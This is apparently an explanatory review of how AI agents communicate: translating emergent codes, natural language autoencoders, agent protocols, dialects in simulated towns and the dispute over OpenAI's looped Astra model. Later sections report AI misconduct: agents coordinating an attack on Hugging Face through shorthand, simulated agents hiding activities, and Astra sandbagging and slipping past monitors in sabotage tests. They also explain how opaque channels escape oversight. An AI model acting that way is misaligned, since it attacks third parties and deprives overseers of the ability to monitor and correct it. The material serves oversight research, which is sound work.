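In the mixed code, each of the six words rules out half of the objects that m covers, so any one-word translation is worse than none. The translation "large and red, or small and blue" would work, but Andreas and colleagues chose translations from a fixed list of words and short phrases that people had used.

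Andreas and colleagues also considered matching what the listener does instead of what it believes. In their example, one language has a word for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. The target is a large hexagon, and the listener has to pull the lever, marked "large" or "small", that matches its size. "Many" is the closest description, but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. A translator designed only to produce the right action would therefore tell the listener something false. They chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them.

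They proved that this choice limits the loss in performance in simple games with one message and one action. If q is at most D (using natural logarithms), a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in reward, where reward ranges from 0 to 1. The guarantee is loose. For "large" in the attribute code, it allows a loss of 46 percentage points, though a listener who only had to name the object's size would lose nothing.

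The researchers tested the method on colours, photographs of birds, and a driving game in which two cars that can't see each other must avoid colliding. In each test, the listener had to decide which of two candidates or situations a message referred to, so random guessing would be right half the time. A simple model fitted to people's descriptions stood in for the human listener, and it agreed with real people 77 to 83 percent of the time.

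| Speaker and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent to agent, no translation | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Person to model of a person, no translation | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Agent to model of a person, translated | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Person to agent, translated | 73% | 60% | 61% |

For colours and birds, the translated messages were about as informative as people's own words, but much less informative than the original messages were to another agent. In the driving game, where a message can be about position, plans or timing, the translations were only slightly better than guessing.

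### Translating without matched situations

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, used a technique developed for human languages that have few translated texts. Their agents played a referential game with ten photographs at a time and messages of six symbols. The translator learned from the agents' messages and from English captions, without being told which message and caption belonged to the same photograph:

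1. Start with a language model trained on English.
2. Train it further on the agents' messages, so that it represents both languages in the same way.
3. Have it translate messages into English and back, and train it to recover the originals. Do the same with captions, starting from English.

The researchers varied how the game chose the nine wrong photographs. BLEU measures the word sequences each translation shares with the closest of five captions, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is another model's rating of how well the translation fits the photograph.

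| Wrong photographs | Agents' success | BLEU | Fit to photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each from a different category | 78% | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| Same category (other giraffes) | 71% | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| Chosen at random | 80% | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Same broad group (a cow for a giraffe) | 77% | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Any, with untrained agents | 14% | 0.1 | 0.151 |

Translation worked best when the wrong photographs came from different categories. Theory predicts that messages will follow categories in this same condition. Translation worked worst when the wrong photographs came from the same broad group, where the agents used the most varied messages. Agents that had to tell one giraffe from another used fewer symbols. Levy and colleagues suspect that these agents signalled low-level features such as angle and background, and that the small, predictable set of symbols made translation easier.

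These translations are far from reliable enough for an overseer. Real captions scored 0.29 for fit, and even the best translations closed less than a third of the gap between untrained agents' scores and that figure. They usually named the main object but sometimes added things that weren't there, such as a mouse. The same technique scored only 5.7 BLEU when translating Chinese captions into English, with fewer captions to learn from, so much of the weakness may come from the technique rather than the agents' codes.

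### Extracting rules instead of sentences

Another approach is to write a dictionary. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* describes an algorithm that groups messages by one attribute of the picture, for example putting all messages for filled circles together. It then looks for message positions that hold the same symbol throughout a group, links positions that vary together, and discards positions that never vary in any group.

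In one code from a game with drawings of two shapes, seven of the ten symbols in each message never changed. When the other three were all symbol 10, both shapes were filled in but of different kinds. The analysis found no symbol that indicated how the shapes were arranged. A fluent translation could easily have hidden this by making up an arrangement.

But the agents in the drawing game succeeded only 24 to 36 percent of the time. With photographs they succeeded 94 to 95 percent, but their codes had almost no structure to extract. For one speaker, each rule covered a whole message, such as one string for "skateboarding".

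Researchers using ASRD must also list the attributes in advance. If they listed size, colour and shape, ASRD would find that the last letter of the mixed code stands for shape. It would find no meaning for the first letter unless they had also listed "large and red, or small and blue" as an attribute.

### Natural language autoencoders

The most recent translators describe the internal states of language models, so a similar tool might be able to translate latent communication. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the pairs of models described earlier, in which one model writes a description of a state and the other rebuilds the state from that description.

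Both models first train on English summaries of the text that the monitored model has just read. They then train together, and the writer earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt state is to the original. A penalty discourages the writer from changing its language too much. The rebuilt states account for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the original states after the first stage and 60 to 80 percent by the end.

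As in a referential game, the reward does not require the two models to keep to English. In early runs that skipped the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. With the summaries, the text stayed readable, although its quality declined during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so little of the information depended on exact wording. This is good evidence against a code hidden in word choice or punctuation, but weaker evidence against a consistent swap of meanings, such as using "dog" to mean "cat", which paraphrasing or translation would probably preserve.

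Denamganaï tested whether pairs of models had developed private conventions. For each description, the test compared how well the rebuilding model from the same pair and one trained in a different pair could pick out a true account of a conversation. With descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's states, the model from the different pair did as well as the one from the same pair. With Gemma-3-12B, the model from the same pair scored 12 points higher, which suggests a private convention, but the difference reversed when the true account was reworded.

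Private conventions were not the main problem. Denamganaï had a model write short, true accounts of each of 96 conversations, along with false versions that changed one or two claims. A language model standing in for a human overseer then tried to pick the true account, using either the conversation itself or the autoencoder's description. Some false versions are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï also measured the score, A₀, with evidence from the wrong conversation. The gain is (A − A₀)/(1 − A₀), where A is the score with the right evidence. The table gives the results for Qwen.

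| Evidence | True account against accounts of other conversations | True account against altered versions | Altered versions, wrong evidence | Gain on altered versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | 97.0% | 99.9% | 60.3% | 99.7% |
| Description | 85.7% | 61.5% | 56.3% | 12% |

The descriptions were good enough to identify the conversation but contained little that could distinguish a true account of it from a similar false one. For Gemma, the gain on altered versions was 26 percent. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the conversation, because a model that had read it selected the false versions, but the gap is too large for this bias to explain fully. Checking facts about a visible conversation should be easier than checking a model's hidden intentions.

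Descriptions can provide useful leads even if their details are often wrong. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for and find training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They recommend relying on themes that recur across several descriptions, since these themes were true more often than specific details.

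### Where translation breaks down

The mixed code's letter m has an exact but awkward English translation. For categories based on fine visual detail, like those of the agents that could communicate about random noise, the only accurate translation might be a long list of measurements. A translator trained on captions would still produce a caption, and the reader couldn't tell from it that the agents' category was different.

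Translation fails differently when the code changes. If the agents using the attribute code swap m and p, they still succeed every time, and an old dictionary still produces fluent descriptions, but every description gives the wrong size. Agents can develop codes that differ this much even for the same game. Levy and colleagues found that how well a photograph's message translated in one training run didn't predict how well it translated in another.

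Developers also keep retraining language models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that auditors will often receive an altered copy of the model an autoencoder was trained on, and that training a new autoencoder for each copy would cost more than the audit. The old autoencoder may still work after small changes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its reconstructions got noticeably worse only for the largest model tested. When models were trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, describing how their states differed from the original models' states revealed the word in most cases. Neither result covers agents that change their communication code while working together.

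An accurate translation can also omit the part that matters. Denamganaï asked Qwen multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and selected cases in which the hint changed the answer. In comparison cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal states could tell the two kinds of case apart fairly well, ranking a random pair correctly about 73 percent of the time. But the 465 descriptions of those states covered the question and its topic, and none mentioned a hint. None of Gemma's 630 descriptions did either, although the cases were easier to tell apart from its states. Denamganaï read only one position in each text, so descriptions from other positions might have included the hint.

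### Testing a translation

One way to check for omissions is to translate a message into English and back, then see whether the receiver responds to the result as it did to the original. Levy and colleagues suggest a test of this kind for future work. The results for the attribute code would depend on the translator as follows, with a person who knows only English as a comparison.

| Translator | Receiver's success with the message translated and restored | Person's success with the English |
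| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 100% | 100% |
| Leaves out shape | 50% | 50% |
| Swaps "large" and "small" in both directions | 100% | 0% |

When a message is translated into English and back into the agents' code, the receiver's behaviour reveals whether the English left out a shape. It doesn't reveal whether the English swapped two words, because the second translation reverses the swap. Reconstruction scores cannot show that a protocol is readable for the same reason. The remedy is to have a person, or a separately trained translator, turn the English back into the agents' code.

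A test of translation is also informative only if the receiver depends on the messages. When Andreas and colleagues replayed people's recorded moves in the driving game and translated their words for an agent, 67 percent of the cars reached their goals, compared with 64 percent when the translations were chosen at random. A test in which random translations do almost as well can't be used to distinguish good translators from bad ones, so tests need to include a random baseline.

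Editing a translation can show whether a particular claim in it matters. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the description of its state mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbits to mice, converted the old and new descriptions back into states, and added the difference between those states to the model's own state. About half the time, the new line ended with a word such as "mouse" or "house". Such tests need to measure the monitored model's response. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that changing a claim can affect the model that rebuilds states from descriptions even if the monitored model isn't sensitive to the same change. Even when an edit works, the description may be incomplete.

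An autoencoder's description may also not come from the internal state at all. The model that writes it may be able to guess the surrounding text and summarise that instead. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses facts that a model may be unable or unwilling to state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. To check that the knowledge is hidden, the researchers first ask the model for it directly, in 32 wordings.

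Even a faithful translation reduces the savings that justified the opaque code. An autoencoder's description of a single state can run to nearly 500 tokens. A HyLaT message contains six vectors, so describing each at that length would take about 3,000 tokens. HyLaT saved 433 tokens per question compared with trained text agents, so if all tokens count equally, translating one message would cancel the savings on about seven questions. The translator can run afterwards without slowing the agents down, but an overseer who wanted to keep most of the savings could read only a small sample of the messages.

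## Reports from systems in use

Developers of working systems have mostly avoided the need to translate messages by having agents send text and labelled data. Reports of other kinds of communication come mainly from demonstrations, long simulations and one large security incident. Outsiders can check some of these reports much more easily than others.

A single well-documented case can prove that something happens, but not how often. If a system ran once and its agents developed a dialect, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of runs that produce a dialect is 2.5 to 100 percent. Selective reporting adds to the uncertainty, because people publish a strange transcript and ignore thousands of ordinary ones. A case also can't show why something happened unless someone runs the same agents without the suspected cause.

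### Text and labelled data by default

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way to connect language models to tools and sources of data. A tool provider's program first supplies a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model's side sends a message in JSON, a common format for labelled data. The main part of a request for a weather forecast might look like this:

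`"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Leeds"}`

A person can see what the message asks for, and ordinary software can process it without a language model.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in April 2025, connects agents with one another:

1. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to contact it.
2. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which may contain text, files or labelled data.
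3. If the request needs more than a quick reply, the first agent opens a task and reports its progress with labels such as "working", "input required" or "completed".
4. It returns the result in the same kinds of format.

A2A lets agents work together without access to one another's memory or internal states, which suits companies that don't want to reveal how their agents work.

These standards specify the format of messages, but not what agents write in them. A2A would accept both a full English sentence and "@D8fB", the string from the GlossoGen experiment. An overseer could record the string and see which task it belonged to, but might not understand it.

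Readable labels and descriptions also use tokens. In November 2025, Anthropic gave an example of an agent connected to many tools that used 150,000 tokens, mostly on tool descriptions and on data passing through the model from one tool to another. When the agent instead wrote a short program that loaded only the tools it needed and moved data directly between them, it used 2,000 tokens. This is a developer's illustration, not a measurement across real workloads, but it suggests that a readable system can waste many tokens for reasons unrelated to readability, since a person can read the program too.

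### Agora

Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, proposed that agents should choose the form of a message according to how often they need to send it. Natural language can express almost any request, but a language model has to interpret every message. A fixed format is cheap to process but handles only the requests its designers planned for. Their system, Agora, combines the two:

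1. Two agents begin by exchanging requests in natural language.
2. If they keep making the same kind of request, they agree on a format for it and describe the format in a plain-text document.
3. Each agent's language model writes a short program, called a routine, that produces or reads messages in that format.
4. Later messages include a code that identifies the document, and the routines handle them without a language model.
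5. If a routine fails or a new kind of request comes up, the agents return to natural language.

Other agents can find the document and adopt the same format.

The routine pays for itself after enough messages. If a natural-language exchange costs c, a routine exchange costs r, and agreeing on and writing the routine costs S, the routine is cheaper when the number of exchanges, n, satisfies

n > S/(c − r).

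Suppose natural language costs 2 cents per exchange, the routine costs almost nothing and the setup costs 5 cents. By the third exchange, the agents have saved money overall. For a request they make only once, the setup would more than double the cost.

In a demonstration with 100 agents, Marro and colleagues spent $7.67 on language models when the agents used Agora and $36.23 when they used only natural language, a saving of 79 percent. The saving comes from using the language model less often, so it doesn't depend on the messages being short or hard to read. The agents develop the message format without a designer and document it themselves. A person who has the document can read the messages, provided the routines that handle them follow it correctly.

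The demonstration is good evidence that agents can save money this way when they repeat similar requests. But the researchers simulated the network and chose its mix of requests, and a network with more one-off requests would save less. The comparison also left out opaque codes, as well as formats written by human programmers, which would avoid the cost of negotiation. It therefore measures the saving from replacing conversation with routines, not the cost of readability.

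Agora's developers released software, and surveys of agent protocols in 2025 discussed Agora alongside MCP and A2A. Large companies backed MCP and A2A instead. Two agents can still use Agora's central idea within A2A by agreeing on a format for the data in their messages.

### GibberLink

In February 2025, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built GibberLink at a hackathon in London. In their widely shared video, an AI agent phones a hotel about a wedding, and another AI agent answers. When the agents identify each other as AI, they switch from spoken English to rapid electronic chirps.

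The chirps came from ggwave, a public program for sending data by sound. It splits a message into groups of four bits and represents each group with one of 16 frequencies. Six tones play at once, each in its own frequency range, so each chord carries 24 bits, or three characters of plain English text. The receiving program identifies the frequencies, uses error-correction data to repair some mistakes, and recovers the text exactly.

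A person listening to the call would not understand it, but anyone with a recording and the public software could decode it. The sound code is only a different way to transmit English. It is much easier to check than the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce, because decoding recovers the original message rather than a model's interpretation.

GibberLink's chirps may not be faster than speech. According to its documentation, ggwave sends between 8 and 16 bytes per second. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 15 characters per second, counting spaces, and each character of plain English takes one byte. The chirps would save time mainly if the agents also shortened their messages. They more certainly save computation, since neither agent has to generate or recognise speech.

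Anyone can repeat the demonstration, so it is strong evidence that voice agents can switch to a code that people can't follow by ear. It is not evidence that agents do this on their own, because the developers supplied the code and instructed the agents to use it. It also isn't evidence that such codes are widely used. Showing that would require records from commercial phone systems.

### Dialects in Emergence's simulated towns

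The experiment that drew the most attention in 2026 came from Emergence, a New York company that develops AI agents and ways to keep them under control. Emergence placed agents in simulated towns for weeks and did not give them a code. The agents had jobs and memories, earned and spent a currency, voted on rules, and could use more than 120 tools. They also received real news and New York weather reports.

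*Emergence World* (2026) describes the platform and its first experiment, which ran for 15 days. The dialects come from the second experiment, which Emergence published in September 2026 and *The Guardian* reported on 15 September. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the second experiment ran 80 agents in eight worlds for 16 days. Seven worlds each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth mixed them. Within days, human reviewers had trouble with many of the messages.

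| Agents' model | Messages reviewers could not follow |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini | about 55% |
| OpenAI | about 50% |
| Claude | over 40% |
| DeepSeek | about 20% |
| Qwen and Mistral | few (no figure reported) |

These figures come second-hand from a blog, but Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) also reports that people could not understand up to half of the messages.

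The researchers worked out what many of the new expressions meant. SmarterArticles and Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) give these examples:

| Expression | Used by | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "name-first" | Claude agents | putting your own name to a claim, and so taking responsibility for it |
| "clean null" | OpenAI agents | a confirmed absence of any signal, treated as evidence |
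| "cold read" | the mixed world | a check by someone with no stake in the outcome |
| "forge-smith" | DeepSeek agents | an agent that builds tools for others |
| "the ledger remembers" | Mistral agents | your past behaviour will affect how others judge you |

With this list, a reader can understand some sentences that at first seem like nonsense. A Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" are independent reviewers, so the paper had been through three reviews and improved with each. Other sentences remain obscure, such as a DeepSeek agent's statement that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". The agents used "demurrage" for a tax on idle wealth, but that definition doesn't explain what the "valve" is.

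SmarterArticles argues that the dialects are compressed English, which fits the examples with known meanings. But the compression barely reduced the experiment's token use. "Cold read" is about seven words shorter than its definition, and the mixed world's agents used it 1,472 times, saving roughly 10,000 words in an experiment that used close to 50 billion tokens. "The ledger remembers" appeared more than 5,000 times, or over 300 times a day, and repeating a slogan so frequently saves few tokens, if any.

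The Mistral agents' messages remained mostly readable despite this slogan. A group can have its own expressions without becoming hard to follow, so counting new expressions is a poor way to measure how unreadable its messages are. Several of the expressions concern trust and evidence, which may reflect the towns' reputation system. Agents that had to keep track of other things would probably have coined different terms.

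### Dialect or difficult prose

Some of the reviewers' difficulty may have been unrelated to shared conventions. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models use several constructions known to be hard for people to process more often than paraphrases of the same text do. These include rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and sentences with inanimate subjects. The Emergence quotations contain examples of the last two, such as "ghosted" and a paper described as eating. A model might write this way before it had developed any shared conventions.

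Missing context could also explain part of the difficulty. The experiment involved more than 850,000 calls to language models, which used an average of nearly 59,000 tokens each. Most of those tokens were probably text the agent read before writing, including memories and earlier messages. A reviewer who saw only the latest message would lack that context and be at a great disadvantage.

Three comparisons would help to separate these explanations. Reviewers could read messages from the first hours and the last days to see how much harder the messages became to understand. Another group could read the same messages with a glossary. A third could read messages between people who had worked together for two weeks, because the 55 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well outsiders understand human shorthand. Reviewers should also explain what they think each message means,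 because the published percentages omit messages that reviewers misunderstood without noticing.

The ranking of the models is less reliable than the finding that dialects occurred. In a September essay, Baronchelli points out that Emergence ran each world only once. A second Gemini world might have been easier to read than a second Qwen world. The difference could come from chance rather than the models, as it did with the DORA agents in Diplomacy.

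Outsiders also lacked the data to check the language findings, because as of 23 September 2026 Emergence had not released the full transcripts. It had released only the agents' profiles, the town rules, the settings and replays of each world. The quotations show that agents coined expressions and that others adopted them. The percentages are weaker evidence, because nobody outside the company could check them against a new sample of messages.

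Some news reports went further and suggested that the agents were secretive. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's coverage, mentions that the agents tried to hide their activities after Emergence exposed them to events such as phishing attacks and false information. However, agents can hide an activity without inventing words to do so. Baronchelli thinks Emergence has not shown that its agents created an entirely new language or deliberately concealed their conversations. Researchers could test for concealment by telling some agents that people were reading their messages and others that nobody was, then comparing how readable the messages were.

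### New words across many groups

In a later study of far more groups of agents, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), Baronchelli and colleagues traced new names through 2,557,395 messages from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. The agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared. Adoption was associated with exposure to a name and was highest among agents close to the one that coined it.

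Shorter names caught on more often in the towns and on the social network. Agents may prefer short names, or they may give short names to things they expect to mention often. Either way, these agents differ from the small networks of Chaabouni and colleagues, which used their longest messages for the most common inputs. The names that spread through a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. An outsider might not recognise such a name but could learn it as easily as the name of a new product.

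Follow-up experiments suggest why the agents coin names. Agents gave labels to objects that had no distinguishing features to describe. Separate populations settled on different conventions, as theory predicts when many codes work equally well. A glossary compiled from one company's agents might therefore be useless for another's, even if both use the same model.

Earlier research had shown that a group can settle on a shared word without planning to. Baronchelli recounts a 2015 experiment he ran with Damon Centola in which pairs of people saw a face and earned a reward if they gave it the same name. They could see their current partner's choice but not the rest of the group's. A single name eventually took over when anyone could be paired with anyone, but different names could survive in different parts of the group when people met only certain others. Language models in a similar experiment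 also reached shared conventions.

Group size can also change the outcome. In another study that Baronchelli describes, adding or removing language-model agents could strengthen a bias, create a new one or reverse the preference individual agents had shown. Results from Emergence's groups of ten therefore may not carry over to systems with hundreds of agents.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI evaluations discovered a shared message board. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated partly through shorthand such as "HOLD" and "VETO". In a June 2026 count of the new languages that agents had proposed on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, more were meant to save tokens than to avoid human oversight.

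## The argument over what to deploy

Lazaridou and Baroni wrote in 2020 that neural networks would be more useful in everyday life if they could solve problems by communicating with one another and with people. Agents can communicate with one another without being able to communicate with people, but for years this made little practical difference. When Boldt and Mortensen reviewed possible applications in 2024, they found none that emergent communication had definitively helped.

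Their review left out systems that had simply learned from human text, but the choice has since become a practical one in those systems. Language-model agents start with English, which already works, so their developers have to decide whether to keep it, let the agents shorten it, or replace it with internal states. The main advocates of replacing it are researchers who build latent communication, such as Zou and colleagues. AI safety researchers make most of the case for keeping English, and some Microsoft executives have also argued for it since September 2026.

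### The case for efficient codes

HyLaT provides the best evidence that efficient codes save time. Its agents pass their explanations as vectors. They took about a quarter as long as text agents with the same training and were only slightly less accurate. Such savings add up when each agent must wait for the previous one. If a job involved ten of HyLaT's test questions in sequence, the text agents would take 55 seconds at the reported averages and the HyLaT agents would take 15. That difference could decide whether a system is usable when a caller is waiting on the line.

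But developers can cut much of the same cost while still using text, by training agents for the task or by having ordinary programs handle repeated requests, as Agora does. Only the savings beyond what these methods achieve count in favor of an opaque code.

People also read very few of the messages that agents exchange, so paying for them to be in English looks wasteful. Running Emergence's simulated towns for 16 days took more than 850,000 calls to language models. At one minute per call, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one person would need about seven years to read them all.

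Software can read the agents' messages, though. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for this monitoring. People also go back to old messages after an accident, and they can't know beforehand which ones they will need.

Supporters of latent communication add that words lose information. An agent that writes "the second source looks unreliable" leaves out how unreliable it is and why, although its internal state may have contained both. The experiments with latent communication suggest that this loss matters most when the sender has something the receiver lacks, such as a private document.

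The strongest objection to text is that a readable message may not reflect what the agents are doing. Facebook's negotiating agents wrote "I agree" before making a counter-offer. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. A fluent but misleading record may leave an overseer worse off than no record, because the overseer will trust it.

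If developers penalise messages that look suspicious during training, agents can get more reward by making their messages look innocent, whether or not their behaviour improves. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that, to avoid this, the company rewards the results of a model's private reasoning and tries not to supervise the reasoning itself. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users, mainly so that nobody would later feel pressure to make it presentable. LangGround, by contrast, rewards agents directly for messages that resemble English, which makes the messages easier to read but gives the agents no added reason to make them true.

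Switching to vectors wouldn't solve this, because an agent can mislead in any code. With vectors, the overseer also has to rely on a translator that may be wrong. The objection does mean that developers need to check whether agents' messages match their behaviour.

### The case for readable messages

Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for monitoring what models write while they reason. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes its next token, so on hard problems it uses its written reasoning, or chain of thought, as working memory, which an automated monitor can read. Because training rewards the final answer and doesn't directly supervise the reasoning, the reasoning may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

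Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts that the authors, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this opportunity "fragile". Later in 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

The argument applies only partly to messages between agents. An agent that depends on a partner has to send something the partner can use, much as a model that depends on its notes has to write useful ones. But while developers try to leave private reasoning unsupervised, Pachocki points out that models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and that developers have to supervise many of these exchanges. This supervision gives agents a reason to make their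 messages look good that they don't have for their private notes.

The GlossoGen experiment gives another reason to start monitoring early, because a supervisor who starts reading the messages only after an accident may find only strings like "@D8fB".

Investigators have already depended on readable records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, interviewed in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026). The agents' message boards also helped. If the agents had exchanged caches instead, nobody could have searched their messages for the word "VETO". At the 29 megabytes per 1,000 tokens of the small model described earlier, a single 1,000-token message from each of about 700 agents would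 have come to 20 gigabytes of numbers.

Stored vectors have some value as evidence. An investigator can rerun the receiving model with a message removed or replaced and see what changes, which tests cause and effect better than reading messages does. But this requires exactly the same models and inputs, and it shows only that a message mattered, not what it meant.

Readable messages also let a person take an agent's place. Suppose an agent that schedules hospital porters fails. If the agents work in English, a nurse can read the last few requests and type a reply to the next one. If they exchange hidden states, the nurse can't read the requests or write a reply that the other agents could use. In Karten and colleagues' experiment, people searching for a lost child worked with an unfamiliar code, but it had only nine tokens.

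English doesn't guarantee a smooth takeover either. People in the driving experiment crossed the junction more safely when the agents sent fewer messages, so agents that write English at machine speed may still overwhelm the nurse. The other agents would need to slow down when a person joins, and the nurse would need a summary of what had happened.

A new model that reads English can immediately join a team that communicates in English, while exchanging hidden states with a different model usually requires a translator and, as Liu points out, access to both models' internals. A company that runs many copies of one model on its own machines has neither problem, so latent communication is easiest to introduce there.

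### Text at the handovers

Mixed designs use text only where people are likely to need it. Agents would write a readable message when they make a decision, hand over work or request an irreversible action, and would use an efficient code for everything else. HyLaT divides its messages roughly this way.

The text at a handover may leave out what determined the decision. For example, three agents might assess loan applications, with two exchanging vectors about an applicant and the third writing "refuse: income too low". If the vectors also conveyed the applicant's postcode, and the postcode changed the decision, the written reason would be false and nothing at the handover would reveal it.

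A designer could look for this with the replacement test suggested earlier for HyLaT. But some decisions may change only because mismatched vectors disrupt the receiver, so the designer would also need to try smaller edits, such as swapping in vectors from an application that differs only in its postcode.

Agents can also make important choices before the step a designer marks as the decision. If an agent privately narrows 40 suppliers to three and then explains only why it prefers one of the three, most of the choice goes unexplained. Requiring text for the shortlist too would help, but each extra requirement reduces the efficiency gains.

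Some researchers want to draw the boundary by limiting opaque serial depth, the longest chain of sequential operations a system performs without passing through readable text. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, points out that developers can calculate a version of this measure from a system's design before training, whereas it is unclear how to measure monitorability itself.

It is much less clear where the limit belongs. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 essay, quotes the researcher Fabien Roger's definition, under which a system relies mainly on text if no chain of more than 100,000 operations bypasses words or pieces of words. One pass through GPT-3, a 2020 model, takes about 400 operations, so the definition would allow 250 passes between words.

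A limit that high would permit latent communication. In LatentMAS, three agents in turn each take 40 to 80 latent steps before the fourth writes an answer, for a total of 120 to 240 passes, or 48,000 to 96,000 operations at GPT-3's rate. A team whose members exchange no words could therefore still count as relying mainly on text by Roger's definition. Roger was defining reliance on text for AI in general, not proposing a rule for messages, but a depth limit can be a poor fit for a team of agents.

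Geoffrey Irving, another researcher quoted in the essay, objects to such limits even for a single model. Experts in the mathematics of circuits told him that limiting a circuit's depth achieves little unless the limit is very low, and he calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) acknowledges that agents can also share parts of their caches, which could hide a lot of communication while adding little depth.

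A simpler boundary for messages is the channel they use. Under the proposal, companies would disclose whether their agents communicate in internal states, store shared memories in that form or receive parts of one another's caches. An outside evaluator could check the answers by interviewing employees, without seeing the full design. These questions have fairly clear answers, unlike the question of which decisions are important enough to need text. The answers don't show whether the text is complete or honest, so the proposal also includes stress tests in which researchers train or prompt models to communicate in ways that are hard to monitor.

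### The quarrel over Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a technique called recurrent depth. An ordinary language model sends each token through its layers once, while a model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, sends it through some of the layers several times before writing the next token. Running 32 layers twice takes about as many sequential steps as running 64 layers once. This lets developers get more out of a smaller, cheaper model, but the extra steps produce no text to read.

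The argument that followed was about how one model reasons, not about messages between agents, but it is relevant here as the most public dispute so far over whether a developer may give up readability for performance.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Several experts in Kahn's report were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

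Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Korbak, the 2025 paper's first author, soon said something similar. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses loops.

Greenblatt welcomed the figure but pointed out that it would also fit a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked:

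- whether OpenAI could readily run Astra with many more loops and get better performance
- whether Astra's hidden reasoning was a bigger advance than the trend would predict
- whether the design made it natural to add far more loops in later models

Raschka, who writes about how language models work, found the technique itself less alarming. Looping adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. A larger model can also get by with fewer written steps.

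*How concerned should we be* accepts this comparison for models of equal depth, but points out that nobody can add layers to an ordinary model after training, whereas a looped model may be able to run more loops than it usually did in training. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64. But more loops don't always help. The largest looped model in the essay's review of published work, with 20 billion parameters, used only two. The review is weak evidence about how a model the size of Astra would behave, because the essay's author had an AI model write it and had not read most of the papers.

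On 3 September, OpenAI reported that tests had shown Astra to be harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the cause. When testers told it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that it hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. The Stack reported that an independent review by Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed the decline.

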